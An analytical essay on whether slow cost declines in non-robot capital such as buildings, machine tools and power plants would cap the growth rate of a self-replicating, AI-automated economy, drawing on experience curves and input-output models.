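# Slow learning in factories, machines and infrastructure as a limit on explosive growth

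## What is the case for ever faster robot growth, and what does it leave out?

Explosive growth means that world output grows about ten times faster than in recent decades. Economists commonly set the threshold at 30% a year, which would double output in a little over two and a half years. Some analysts think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause it once AI systems can do all the thinking that production requires and robots can do all the physical work. Robots would then build factories, the factories would build more robots, and each round would cost less than the one before because producers learn from experience. But a robot factory also needs a building, machine tools, electricity and roads to bring in materials. If these do not get cheaper along with the robots, growth may be a good deal slower than the robots alone would allow.

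Buildings, machines, power plants, grids and robots are physical capital, which means durable things that people have produced and that firms use in production. For its statistics, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis sets the threshold at repeated or continuous use for more than a year (*Private Fixed Investment*, 2019). At present such capital cannot multiply quickly, because machines need people to run them. A firm that doubles its machines but not its staff gets much less than twice the output, and the number of workers in the world grows slowly.

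If robots do the work, that limit no longer applies. Land and raw materials aside, the economy can make every input it uses, so doubling the whole stock of capital, including robots, doubles output. The growth rate then depends on how much a unit of capital produces in a year and what share of output is reinvested. If capital produces half its own value each year and the economy consumes nothing, the capital stock grows by 50% a year. The time capital takes to produce a copy of itself limits growth in such a self-replicating economy.

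Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call this feedback loop "the industrial explosion" in a research note of the same name from the research organisation Forethought. They expect it to start after a similar loop in AI research, since thinking is easier to automate than physical work, and they divide it into three stages. At first AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. More productive individuals would contribute a factor of two, better-run firms a factor of three, and office workers moving into manual jobs another factor of two. Robots and other machines then replace the human workers and begin to produce more machines like themselves. A whole array of factories would reproduce collectively by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would need to build another. In the last stage the machines become very small, because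 small things are quicker to build.

### Experience curves

With unchanging technology, robots would multiply at a constant rate. The case for ever faster growth therefore needs falling costs, and for these Davidson and Hadshar turn to the experience curve. The idea goes back to a 1936 study of aeroplanes by the engineer Theodore Wright, and many people know it as Wright's law. As Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, define it, the cost of a unit falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles, cumulative production being the number of units that producers have ever made. In symbols:

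c = c₀ (X/X₀)^(−b)

Here c is the unit cost at cumulative production X, c₀ is the unit cost at an earlier level X₀, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of X multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage fall per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b).

Davidson and Hadshar express the same thing as n, the number of doublings it takes to halve the cost. After n doublings, the cost is 2^(−bn) times its original value. This equals one half when n = 1/b, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−1/n). The learning rate is 50% if halving the cost takes one doubling, 21% if it takes three, 13% if it takes five, and 7% if it takes ten.

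Solar panels are the standard example. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* page shows cumulative capacity rising from 0.3 megawatts in 1976 to 578,553 in 2019, nearly 21 doublings, while the price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt. The page puts the learning rate, the fall in price with each doubling, at about 20%, the average across published studies. The two endpoints imply a rate closer to 24%; a footnote derives 19.3% from them by mistakenly using a ratio of prices in place of the exponent b. Rockets have a similar record. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of launch costs, finds that each 1% rise in the cumulative payload sent to space goes with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram, or 21% per doubling.

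It is less clear how common such curves are. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) covered 62 technologies and found roughly similar behaviour in all of them, though at very different speeds. In its data, the effect of growing output could hardly be separated from that of passing time. Our World in Data, however, says that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples.

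### The first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of the robot stock in two ways. They begin with the time a dollar's worth of factory takes to produce a dollar of value added, which is the value of what a firm makes less the materials and services it buys. Their appendix gives the US manufacturing figures in billions of dollars, where they must mean trillions, but the error cancels out in the ratio. Manufacturing value added was $2.67 trillion in 2022, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series, and Thomas, in *U.S. Production*, gives $2.9 trillion for 2025. Manufacturers' fixed assets were $5.46 trillion in 2022, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* page, which republishes official data. By these 2022 figures, American factories take 2.05 years to produce value added equal to their own capital, and the 2023 figures give almost the same answer.

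Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that very capable AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to roughly a year or less.

This estimate could be too high or too low. The official stock of fixed assets includes intellectual property, so buildings and equipment alone would produce output equal to their own value sooner. But manufacturers also depend on power plants, mines and railways that belong to other industries. A self-replicating economy would have to double those too, so estimates from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, are a useful check. The calculation also assumes that the economy reinvests all its output, and doubling would take five times as long if it reinvested only a fifth.

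The second estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and if it also works twice as well as the average person, it does work worth about $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 today. At $100,000, the robot pays for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar call this too simplistic and lengthen the doubling time for two reasons. First, robot makers today spread the cost of a factory's building and machinery over perhaps ten years of production, so one year's robots cover only about a tenth of it. If the number of factories has to double in one year, that year's robots must cover the whole cost, and the charge for factory capital goes up tenfold. Second, a new factory takes one to two years to build. A five-month doubling would require building one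 in a matter of weeks, which would cost far more, if it could be done at all.

They think both problems fade at a doubling time of about two years. They calculate that a robot would by then have earned six times its price (24 months divided by five is actually 4.8), while the factory charge would be five times the usual one. The calculation still works because the factory is only part of a robot's cost. They settle on one to two years, then halve it, assuming that human thinking makes up half the cost of building a robot and that AI would supply it almost free. This again gives about a year or less, though they put less weight on this method.

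The estimated time for the first doubling varies. The main text puts it "on the order of a year", while the appendix, after noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled every two years or so, concludes that it would take a few years. The later steps of the argument use one year. For comparison, the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently. Even the two-year doubling time taken directly from the manufacturing data, without any speedup from AI management, would count as explosive growth if the whole economy sustained it.

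### From a year to days or hours

Suppose the cost of making a robot halves. The same output then buys twice as many robots, so their growth rate doubles and their doubling time halves. As robot costs fall along the experience curve, the doubling time falls in proportion. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy cost data for robots, so they gathered figures from other sectors. The last column converts their figures to learning rates using the formula above.

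| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost | Learning rate (own conversion) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical industries | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware industries | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy industries | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Aggregate economy | 3 | 21% |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Agricultural sectors | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

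The evidence behind the rows is uneven. The first four come from Nagy and colleagues, who included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data in a constant unit. This requirement favours standard products such as beer, aluminium, cane sugar and transistors. The rows for the aggregate economy, chips and agriculture rest on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), and they are based on doublings of cumulative research spending. To apply these figures to robots, Davidson and Hadshar have to assume that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. The figure for robots is from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish its raw data. No row covers buildings, machine tools or electricity grids.

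They conclude from the table that the robot stock will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. That range leaves out the slow end of three rows in their own table, where halving the cost takes ten doublings.

They expect energy to limit how far the robot stock can grow. They think raw materials probably will not, since past shortages led to substitutes, greater efficiency and better mining. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the earth. If 5% of that powered humanoid robots as efficient as the human body, which runs on 100 watts, it would be enough for 10¹⁴ robots. Manufacturers have so far made fewer than 10⁵ humanoids, so the stock could grow by a factor of a billion, or about thirty doublings.

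A curve that halves the cost every n doublings also cuts it tenfold every n orders of magnitude. If the doubling time starts at a year and falls at the same rate as cost, nine orders of magnitude of growth shorten it by 9/n orders of magnitude. That gives about six weeks with n = 10, the slowest case in the table, and a few days with n = 5, a conservative value. With n = 3, Davidson and Hadshar's median case, it gives a few hours, and with n = 1, less than a second. They do not rely on that last figure. They take the exercise as support for doubling times of days or weeks, which they had already inferred from fruit flies, which have brains and can behave in fairly complex ways, yet double their numbers in days under ideal conditions.

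How soon all this would happen also depends on the learning rate, because each doubling is shorter than the one before by that percentage. If the first doubling takes a year, all thirty would take just under five years in the median case and seven and a half in the conservative one. Without learning, they would take thirty years.

### The caveat about other capital

Davidson and Hadshar add that one big uncertainty remains, because the calculation "does not consider the other types of physical capital", such as factories, machines and infrastructure. If one of these has a less favourable experience curve, and no alternative has a better one, it could bottleneck growth and lengthen the doubling time.

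A good can hold back the growth of a self-replicating economy only if three conditions are met. First, the economy must need the good. American hotels and restaurants own about $1 trillion of fixed assets, according to CEIC, but robots that make robots could do without nearly all of them. Second, the good must be slow-learning, meaning that its cost falls little, or rises, as producers make more of it. Third, there must be no faster-learning good that can do the same job. Coal power plants have hardly followed Wright's law, but they need not hold back growth if solar panels can supply the electricity instead. Davidson and Hadshar state the second and third conditions explicitly and assume the first.

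Their first estimate of the initial doubling time counts other capital, since it divides by everything that American manufacturers own, including buildings and machinery. But their account of the acceleration leaves out the rest of the economy. It applies a single curve to the whole system, as though a factory hall or a substation got cheaper at the same rate as a humanoid robot.

Davidson and Hadshar also assume that the whole system has as much room to grow as robots do. Humanoids can go through thirty doublings because hardly any exist yet. Builders have been pouring concrete and rolling steel on a vast scale for more than a century, so each further doubling of that experience takes an enormous amount of new construction. They see room for world energy use to rise by only three to four orders of magnitude. If capital in general grew by that much and learning continued at their median rate,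 its doubling time would fall from a year to between two and five weeks (own calculation), which is still far longer than a few hours, and slower learning would make it longer still.

They label the piece a rough research note, published for feedback, and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions, though they don't quantify how much less.

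## How does one slow-learning kind of capital limit the growth of the whole?

If robots get cheaper with every doubling but factory buildings do not, robots will eventually cost almost nothing. Doubling the economy will still require a second set of buildings, which will cost as much as the first. How much this slows growth depends on buildings' initial share of the total cost. We can calculate the slowdown with a small model.

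### Adding up the costs

In the model, the economy uses its capital goods in fixed proportions, so a given number of robots always needs the same floor space, machine tools and power. The economy reinvests everything it produces, and nothing wears out. A good's cost is measured in the working time of existing capital, not dollars, so it halves if the same factories and robots can make the good in half the time.

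To double, the economy has to make a complete copy of everything it owns. Call the starting doubling time T₀, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be each good's share of the cost of that copy. If the cost of good 1 later falls to a fraction f₁ of what it was, that good takes up only s₁f₁ of the original time instead of s₁. Adding up all the goods gives the new doubling time:

T = T₀ × (s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …)

New capital can help make more capital as soon as it is finished. This shortens every doubling by the same proportion and does not change the formula.

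This example starts with a doubling time of 12 months, the starting point in Davidson and Hadshar and also the figure that Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, draws from data on American industry. It assumes that robots make up 20% of the cost and all other capital 80%, and that the cost of robots halves with each doubling. The table shows the doubling time in months as everything doubles ten times, for four learning rates of the other capital (own calculation).

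| Doublings so far | Other capital does not learn | Learns 5% per doubling | Learns 21% | Learns 50%, like the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 10.3 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Years taken by all ten | 8.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

If the other capital learns as fast as the robots, the economy eventually doubles in under nine hours. If it does not learn at all, the doubling time stops falling at 9.6 months, even though a robot by then costs a thousandth of its original price. Nearly all of that fall comes in the first three doublings, while robots are still a noticeable share of the total cost. After that, it hardly matters how fast robot makers learn. Even a 5% learning rate for the other capital speeds growth more over the ten doublings than making robots free would.

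The 20% may overstate the effect of robots. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, models the American economy sector by sector, and in that model free robots and free computing raise the maximum growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year.

Each term in the formula is also a lower limit on the total. If all other goods cost nothing, the economy would still need the time s₁f₁T₀ to copy the first one. *The AI Industrial Explosion* proves a version of this for a full input-output model. Each sector has a payback time, which is the time its capital takes to produce enough of the sector's own output to replace that capital, including what suppliers use. The economy cannot grow faster than one divided by the longest payback time. In an electrified economy running on present-day solar farms, electricity generation has a payback time of 1.57 years because building solar farms takes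 so much power. That alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the whole system grows at 0.48.

The limit on growth can also be spread across several sectors. With today's mix of fuels, no sector in the model has a payback time longer than six weeks, which would allow a growth rate of 9 a year. The whole economy reaches only 1.15 because the sectors need one another's products. Steel mills need machinery, machinery makers need steel, and both need power. Making all energy free raises the maximum only to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods then hold growth back. Removing the worst bottleneck may therefore raise growth less than expected if several others are nearly as limiting.

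### When a cost rises

If the other capital in the example cost 5% more with each doubling, the doubling time would rise to 15.6 months after ten doublings, even with nearly free robots (own calculation).

Mining shows the same effect in a real set of accounts. Miners need more equipment for each tonne as they use up the best deposits, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how growth would change if mines and oil wells needed more capital per unit of output. Doubling the present requirement would lower the growth rate from 0.79 a year to 0.70. The rate would be 0.50 at five times the present requirement, 0.32 at ten times and 0.17 at twenty times. Over that whole range, the doubling time would rise from about eleven months to a little over four years.

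By the cost-share formula, each further multiple should add the same amount to the doubling time, but in these figures the first adds about six weeks and the later ones about ten. The formula leaves out two effects that make the later multiples add more. Mines wear out, so a growing part of the economy's output goes into replacing expensive mines before it can add new ones. Mining equipment is also made largely of mined materials, so when those materials become more expensive, so does the next mine. Oil and gas account for most of the fall in growth. The same series puts the realistic increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc at two to three times over the first several doublings of the economy, and for iron at about one and a half. Together, these five metals would take only 0.02 off the growth rate.

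### Growth that runs away and growth that levels off

Ten doublings are enough to separate the cases in the table, but they differ in kind as well as in speed. Suppose first that one experience curve applies to all capital. Measure the capital stock K in multiples of its starting size, and let g₀ be the starting growth rate. The cost of capital falls as K^(−b), so the growth rate rises as K^b, and the amount added each year is the growth rate times the stock:

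dK/dt = g₀ × K^(1+b)

When b is above zero, the solution is K = (1 − b g₀ t)^(−1/b), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(b g₀). A stock that doubles in twelve months under continuous compounding has g₀ = 0.69 a year. With b = 1/3, Davidson and Hadshar's median case, the stock becomes infinite after 4.3 years. With b = 0.1, which corresponds to a learning rate of 7%, this takes 14 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call this pattern hyperbolic growth and derive it from standard models of research, provided that machines can replace human workers and ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write output as A times K, where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A stays the same, output grows exponentially. If A rises, growth accelerates, and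 the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that output becomes unbounded in finite time in an economy whose productivity rises with the data it collects, even though each additional piece of data is worth less than the last.

The date at which the modelled economy reaches infinity is a useful measure of how quickly growth speeds up, although a real economy would run out of energy or something else first. Each good has a waiting time, 1/(b g₀), which is how long the economy would take to diverge if everything followed that good's curve. With fixed proportions, the waiting time of the whole economy is the average of these, weighted by starting cost share (own calculation). Robots whose cost halves with every doubling have a waiting time of 1.4 years, and capital whose cost falls 5% per doubling has one of 19.5 years.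 If robots start with 20% of costs and the slower-learning capital with 80%, the economy diverges after about 16 years.

If the other capital never learns, its waiting time is infinite, which makes the average infinite too, however small that capital's share. Growth then approaches a constant exponential rate, equal to g₀ divided by the share of the cost that does not fall. Here that rate is 0.69/0.8, or 0.87 a year.

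*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* looks at the feedback in another way, which helps to explain why the acceleration dies out.

The 2026 paper deals with economies that can build up several inputs at once, and uses a matrix to record how strongly each input speeds up the accumulation of the others. Acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, roughly the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is greater than one. In the small model, the corresponding number is one plus b times the share of current costs that still goes on robots. In the example, this number starts at 1.2 and falls to 1.03 after three doublings and 1.0002 after ten (own calculation). It falls because robots make up a shrinking share of costs, even though robot makers are learning as fast as before.

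### A ceiling, a delay or a standstill

People use the word "bottleneck" for three situations with very different consequences. Capital that learns slowly only delays the acceleration. Capital that never learns puts a ceiling on the growth rate. Growth stops only if the economy needs something it cannot make more of.

The ceiling can be high. A continuous rate of 0.87 a year means that output rises by 138% annually, compared with the 30% that counts as explosive. In this model, slow learning alone can keep growth from rising but can never push it below its starting rate. Growth would be below the explosive threshold only if the starting estimate were wrong, people consumed most of the output, or costs rose.

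Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar result without any technological progress. In their model of workers and capital, growth passes 30% a year if the hardware and electricity for a digital worker cost about $15,000 and the economy saves at least a fifth of its output. The calculation leaves out robot bodies and assumes that little capital wears out. If 30% of capital wore out each year, the economy would have to save about 40% of its output to grow as fast.

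They also distinguish growth effects, which last, from level effects, which raise output only once. If everything else stayed expensive, cheap robots would normally have only a level effect. In an ordinary economy, a 25% rise in what capital can produce makes the economy 25% richer once. In a self-replicating economy, however, what capital can produce in a year is the growth rate, so the same 25% rise increases growth permanently. This is why free robots still raise growth even in the worst column of the table.

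Land is the usual example of a resource that could stop growth. Higher output can pay for more buildings even if their cost never falls, but it can't add land. Trammell and Korinek show that if a fixed resource is essential and hard to replace, it eventually limits output, and its owners' share of income approaches 100%. If it is somewhat easier to replace, so that its share of income stays constant, growth continues at the rate of technological progress divided by that share. With a share of 5%, technological progress of 1% supports growth of 20%. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' current share of income below 5% and do not expect a hard limit in the foreseeable future.

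Erdil and Besiroglu are less sure that a bottleneck would prevent explosive growth. Growth has accelerated by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the agricultural era and has met one new bottleneck, slow population growth. From this they estimate a 40% chance that another would appear before growth accelerates tenfold, but a single case is very weak evidence, and they think the true probability is substantially lower. They conclude that delays in investing in physical capital would prevent explosive growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the rest of the economy grew. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so explosive growth would require the world to double the fastest pace on record, with help from AI.

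### If producers can change the mix

The model's most restrictive assumption is that firms use different kinds of capital in fixed proportions. When robots become very cheap and buildings do not, firms will look for ways to use more robots and fewer buildings. They might run three shifts in one hall, pack machines more tightly or work in the open air.

The elasticity of substitution measures how far firms can replace one kind of capital with another when relative prices change. Suppose robots become 10% cheaper relative to buildings. If firms respond by using 5% more robots per building, the elasticity is about 0.5. They then spend less on robots per building, so buildings' share of the cost rises. If they use 10% more robots, the elasticity is one and the shares stay the same. If they use 20% more, it is two and buildings' share falls. In its discussion of labour and capital, *The AI Industrial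 Explosion* describes recipes as locked at an elasticity of zero, meaning that firms must use inputs in fixed proportions.

With an elasticity σ that stays constant, the cost-share formula becomes:

T = T₀ × (s₁f₁^(1−σ) + s₂f₂^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0, this expression is the simple sum again. At σ = 1 it is undefined, but its limit is the product T₀ × f₁^(s₁) × f₂^(s₂). The next table shows the results for the example in which other capital never learns, assuming that firms can adjust the mix freely as prices change (own calculation).

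| Elasticity | Doubling time after ten doublings | Other capital's share of cost by then | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 months | 99.98% | Constant, doubling every 9.6 months |
| 0.5 | 7.8 months | 99.2% | Constant, doubling every 7.7 months |
| 1 | 3.0 months | 80% | Doubling time keeps falling, by 13% per doubling |
| 2 | 1.8 days | 0.4% | Doubling time keeps falling, in the end by nearly 50% per doubling |

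When the elasticity of substitution between the kinds of capital is below one, substitution raises the ceiling on growth but does not remove it. At one or above, there is no ceiling, even though the slow-learning capital is as expensive as ever. At exactly one, the economy accelerates as if all capital learned at a modest rate. Above one, it gradually shifts away from the slow-learning capital.

It is hard to say which row applies to robots and buildings. The best-studied elasticity is between capital and labour, for which Erdil and Besiroglu quote a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 in the United States. If the same range held between robots and other capital, the doubling time in the example would eventually settle between 8 months and a little over 2 (own calculation). But there is no strong reason to think the range carries over. *The AI Industrial Explosion* warns that such estimates come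 from small changes in wages and may not hold if the price of labour collapses. Applying them to a thousandfold fall in the cost of robots would be a far larger extrapolation.

The elasticity of substitution can also change over time. It may fall if firms find the easy replacements early and then run out of them, or rise if a new technology makes more replacements possible. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that steam did the latter around 1800, when coal took over work that had depended on land.

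A slow-learning good may hold back consumption even if the robot factories don't need it. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which human labour is the scarce input. Machines make more machines without people, but consumer goods still need human labour. The capital stock grows rapidly, while consumption grows at a fixed fraction of that rate or, if people are harder to replace, hardly faster than today. A slow-learning good that only households use would likewise hold down living standards and measured output, but not the growth of the machine stock.

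### Amdahl's law

Programmers met the same arithmetic long ago. Amdahl's law gives the most that a program can gain when only part of its work can be made faster. If a fraction p of the running time can be speeded up k times, the whole program runs faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If a tenth of a program's running time goes to steps that must run one after another, adding processors can't make the program more than ten times as fast. This limit comes from the reciprocal of the cost-share formula, with running time in place of cost. When p is 20% and k is 1,024, the speedup is 1.25, the same as 12 months divided by 9.6.

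In the online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's note, one critic complained that it ignored Amdahl's law and basic economics. Robot factories need energy and raw materials, and land and capital complement labour. The critic argued that cheap robot labour would therefore make land and capital scarce and raise their prices, making calculations of how fast robots could double irrelevant.

Davidson answered that the estimate of the first doubling time already includes resources, since capital can add value through mining as well as manufacturing. Davidson also accepted that raw materials are probably hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution below one, but expected that the economy could spend more of its output on getting them. The economy can deal with long building times in a similar way. If a mine takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, it can start many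 more mines at once.

The slow steps in a program have to be done one after another, so more processors don't speed them up, but an economy can put its robots to work on whatever is scarce. This is a good answer to the claim that growth would stop. Erdil and Besiroglu's model of partial automation gives an idea of how much it helps. If machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost and all other resources move to the remaining 10%, output rises tenfold under strict Amdahl conditions, where one task can't substitute for another. With an elasticity of substitution of one third, which is lower than most estimates, their formula gives an increase of about 32-fold.

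The cost-share formula already accounts for the economy spending more and more on the scarce good, and growth still stops accelerating. By the tenth doubling in the example, 99.98% of output goes on other capital, yet the economy still takes 9.6 months to double, because twice as many buildings cost twice as much. Only learning or a replacement would make the next building cheaper. Without either, the limit on growth depends on how much of the starting cost lies in goods that never get cheaper. If that share is 80%, growth can speed up by at most a quarter. If it is 10%, growth can speed up at most tenfold, cutting the doubling time from a year to about five weeks.

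## How much of a self-replicating economy is something other than robots?

Robots and the computers that control them account for about 7% of the cost of copying the economy, based on figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (own calculation). The earlier example assumed 20%. At 7%, making the robots and their computers free would speed up growth by less than 10%. The rest of the cost is non-robot capital and the materials, power and services needed to produce it.

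### What the tables record

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945, Binder recounts, he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The US Census Bureau now asks businesses every five years what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the answers to build input-output tables. The most recent detailed set covers 2017.

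*The AI Industrial Explosion* arranges the data for 398 industries in three matrices, each with a column for every industry and a row for every good.

The first matrix, A, records what each industry uses up. The column for car makers shows how much steel, electricity and other goods go into a dollar's worth of cars.

The second matrix, B, records the capital an industry must own to produce a dollar of output a year. It draws on official records of about sixty kinds of equipment and structures, from metalworking machines to warehouses. Private firms also depend on highways, water systems and public power utilities that they don't own, and adding these raises the total value of capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Buildings and other structures make up about half the value in this matrix.

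The third, D, lists the goods needed each year to replace worn-out capital. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%.

If a good became cheaper to make, the numbers in its industry's column would shrink. Binder's baseline holds the numbers in every column constant, so it includes no learning.

### The fastest steady growth

Suppose every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything. If x is the list of the industries' yearly outputs, then:

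x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The first term on the right is what the industries use up, the second replaces worn-out capital, and the third is new capital. The highest growth rate that satisfies this equation with no negative outputs is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of B(I − A − D)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Roughly, this matrix gives the capital needed, in the industry that makes each good and in all its suppliers, to have one more unit of that good available for investment. Tarasova and Tarasov (2017), in *Dynamic intersectoral models with power-law memory*, derive the same result with the replacement of worn-out capital counted in A. They explain that the largest eigenvalue is the relevant one because any other would require some industry to produce a negative amount.

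The solution is the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who published a more general version in the late 1930s. *Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) describes a closed system in which producers can make goods only from other goods in the system. Von Neumann looked for the largest factor by which the output of every good could exceed the amount of it used as input. The factor has to be the same for all goods, so the goods that are hardest to multiply limit it. In von Neumann's version, producers can also choose among several methods and drop the ones that slow growth, whereas Binder's baseline gives each industry only the method it used in 2017.

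This growth rate matters even if the ultimate goal is to produce something other than machines. According to turnpike theorems, the best long-term plan keeps the economy close to the path of fastest growth for most of the time, much as a driver on a long journey takes the motorway. Today's economy makes too few machines and too many consumer goods to start on that path, and would need several years to reach it.

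A made-up economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes robots, and the other makes machinery, which here stands for all non-robot capital as well as parts and materials. The table gives each industry's requirements in dollars.

| For each dollar of yearly output | Machinery industry | Robot industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery goods used up | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Machinery held as capital | 0.65 | 0.40 |
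| Robots held as capital | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A fifth of all capital wears out each year. Suppose the economy produces $100 of machinery and $5 of robots a year. The two industries use up $33 of machinery goods a year and hold stocks of $67 of machinery and $5 of robots. Replacing what wears out takes another $13.40 of machinery and $1 of robots. That leaves $53.60 of machinery and $4 of robots to add to the stocks, an 80% increase in each. With continuous reinvestment, the economy grows at a rate of 0.80 a year and doubles in a little over ten months.

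Building more robots would not speed up growth. If the economy produced $10 of robots for every $100 of machinery, the machinery would grow at only 73% a year, and the surplus robots would have nothing to work with.

If robots cost nothing, the machinery industry would use up $30 of its $100 output and spend $13 on replacement, leaving $57 to add to a stock of $65. Growth would rise to 0.88. Halving the machinery that both industries need, with the cost of robots unchanged, would raise growth to about 1.6 (own calculation).

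### Results with current methods

An automated economy still has to pay for the robots and computing that replace human workers, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds two industries to the tables, one for robots and one for data centres. Its central estimate is that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it works around the clock. The robot industry buys the same kinds of inputs as makers of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment, and its factories resemble car plants. Data centres supply the computing for both robots and office work. A server with eight processors costs $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling, and replaces about 130 workers.

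The results also depend on how many hours existing plants run. The table shows the growth rate per year at four levels of use.

| Use of existing plants | Robots and computing free | Central costs | Ten times central costs | Doubling time at central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current operations | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 15 months |
| Full production within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 12 months |
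| Emergency, as in wartime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 11 months |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 7 months |

Emergency use means round-the-clock work with realistic pauses for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. Binder expects robot factories to operate somewhere between the last two levels. Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar doubling time by counting only manufacturers' own capital and assuming faster management by AI. Binder's calculation also includes the power plants, mines and roads that manufacturers depend on, and its extra speed comes from longer operating hours.

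Longer operating hours speed up growth so much because they make better use of non-robot capital. At central cost estimates, running continuously instead of at current hours more than doubles the growth rate, whereas making robots and computing free at current hours raises it by only 9%. But a plant that already runs 168 hours a week can't add more, so this gain can happen only once.

### What the fastest-growing economy makes

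At the maximum growth rate, six existing industries that supply capital goods and their materials produce more than three-fifths of all output, compared with about a tenth in the American economy today.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
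| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Robots and data centres together account for only 1.9% of output. This understates their importance because they also use the output of other industries. The metal in a robot counts as metal production, and a data centre's electricity counts as power. Growth rates give a better measure. If robots and computing were free, the growth rate would rise from 0.79 to 0.85 a year, shortening the doubling time by about 7%. By the cost-share formula, they therefore make up about 7% of the cost of copying the economy, including everything their suppliers contribute (own calculation).

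When the same share becomes ten times as expensive, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.48, close to the 0.46 that Binder gets from the full tables. The simple sum of cost shares thus appears to approximate an economy of 400 industries well, at least when only robots and computing change in price.

With a 7% share, learning by robot makers can speed up growth very little. Even if robots and computing became free, each doubling of the economy would take only about three weeks less. If all other capital had a learning rate of just 5%, two doublings would cut the doubling time by 9%, a larger reduction (own calculation). Once robots cost about as much as Binder expects, almost all further acceleration has to come from buildings, machines, power plants and the industries that supply them.

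Robots could matter much more before then. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because manufacturers build few of them and do much of the engineering by hand. The $30,000 figure depends on production at roughly the scale of the car industry, so it already includes a good deal of learning. At ten times the central costs, robots and computing make up nearly half the cost of copying the economy (own calculation), and making them cheaper speeds up growth considerably.

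That phase would probably last only a few doublings of cumulative production. A tenfold fall in cost takes a little over three doublings at a learning rate of 50% and about ten at 21%. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids have been built so far, so ten doublings would bring the total to at most about 100 million. In an economy with more robots than that, most further gains would have to come from elsewhere.

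Slow learning does not, however, rule out roughly annual doubling. Binder's baseline reaches it with buildings as expensive as they were in 2017 and machine tools no better. Davidson and Hadshar forecast that doubling times will later fall from a year to weeks or days, and that fall does depend on non-robot capital.

### How far to trust the figures

The tables describe an economy that employs people and pays them American wages. An automated economy would not need office buildings, driver's cabs or payroll departments, and its firms would have less reason to buy expensive machines to save labour. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore treats the 2017 methods as too conservative and, assuming methods better suited to robots, puts the maximum between 1 and 2 a year.

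Older tables suggest that the direction of past progress matters. If labour is treated as free, the maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. Manufacturers replaced workers with more and better machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. High wages gave firms good reason to use more machines, so this doesn't prove that learning in the machines themselves was slow. But a self-replicating economy would need progress that saves capital, and the past seventy years of manufacturing provide little evidence of how fast that can happen.

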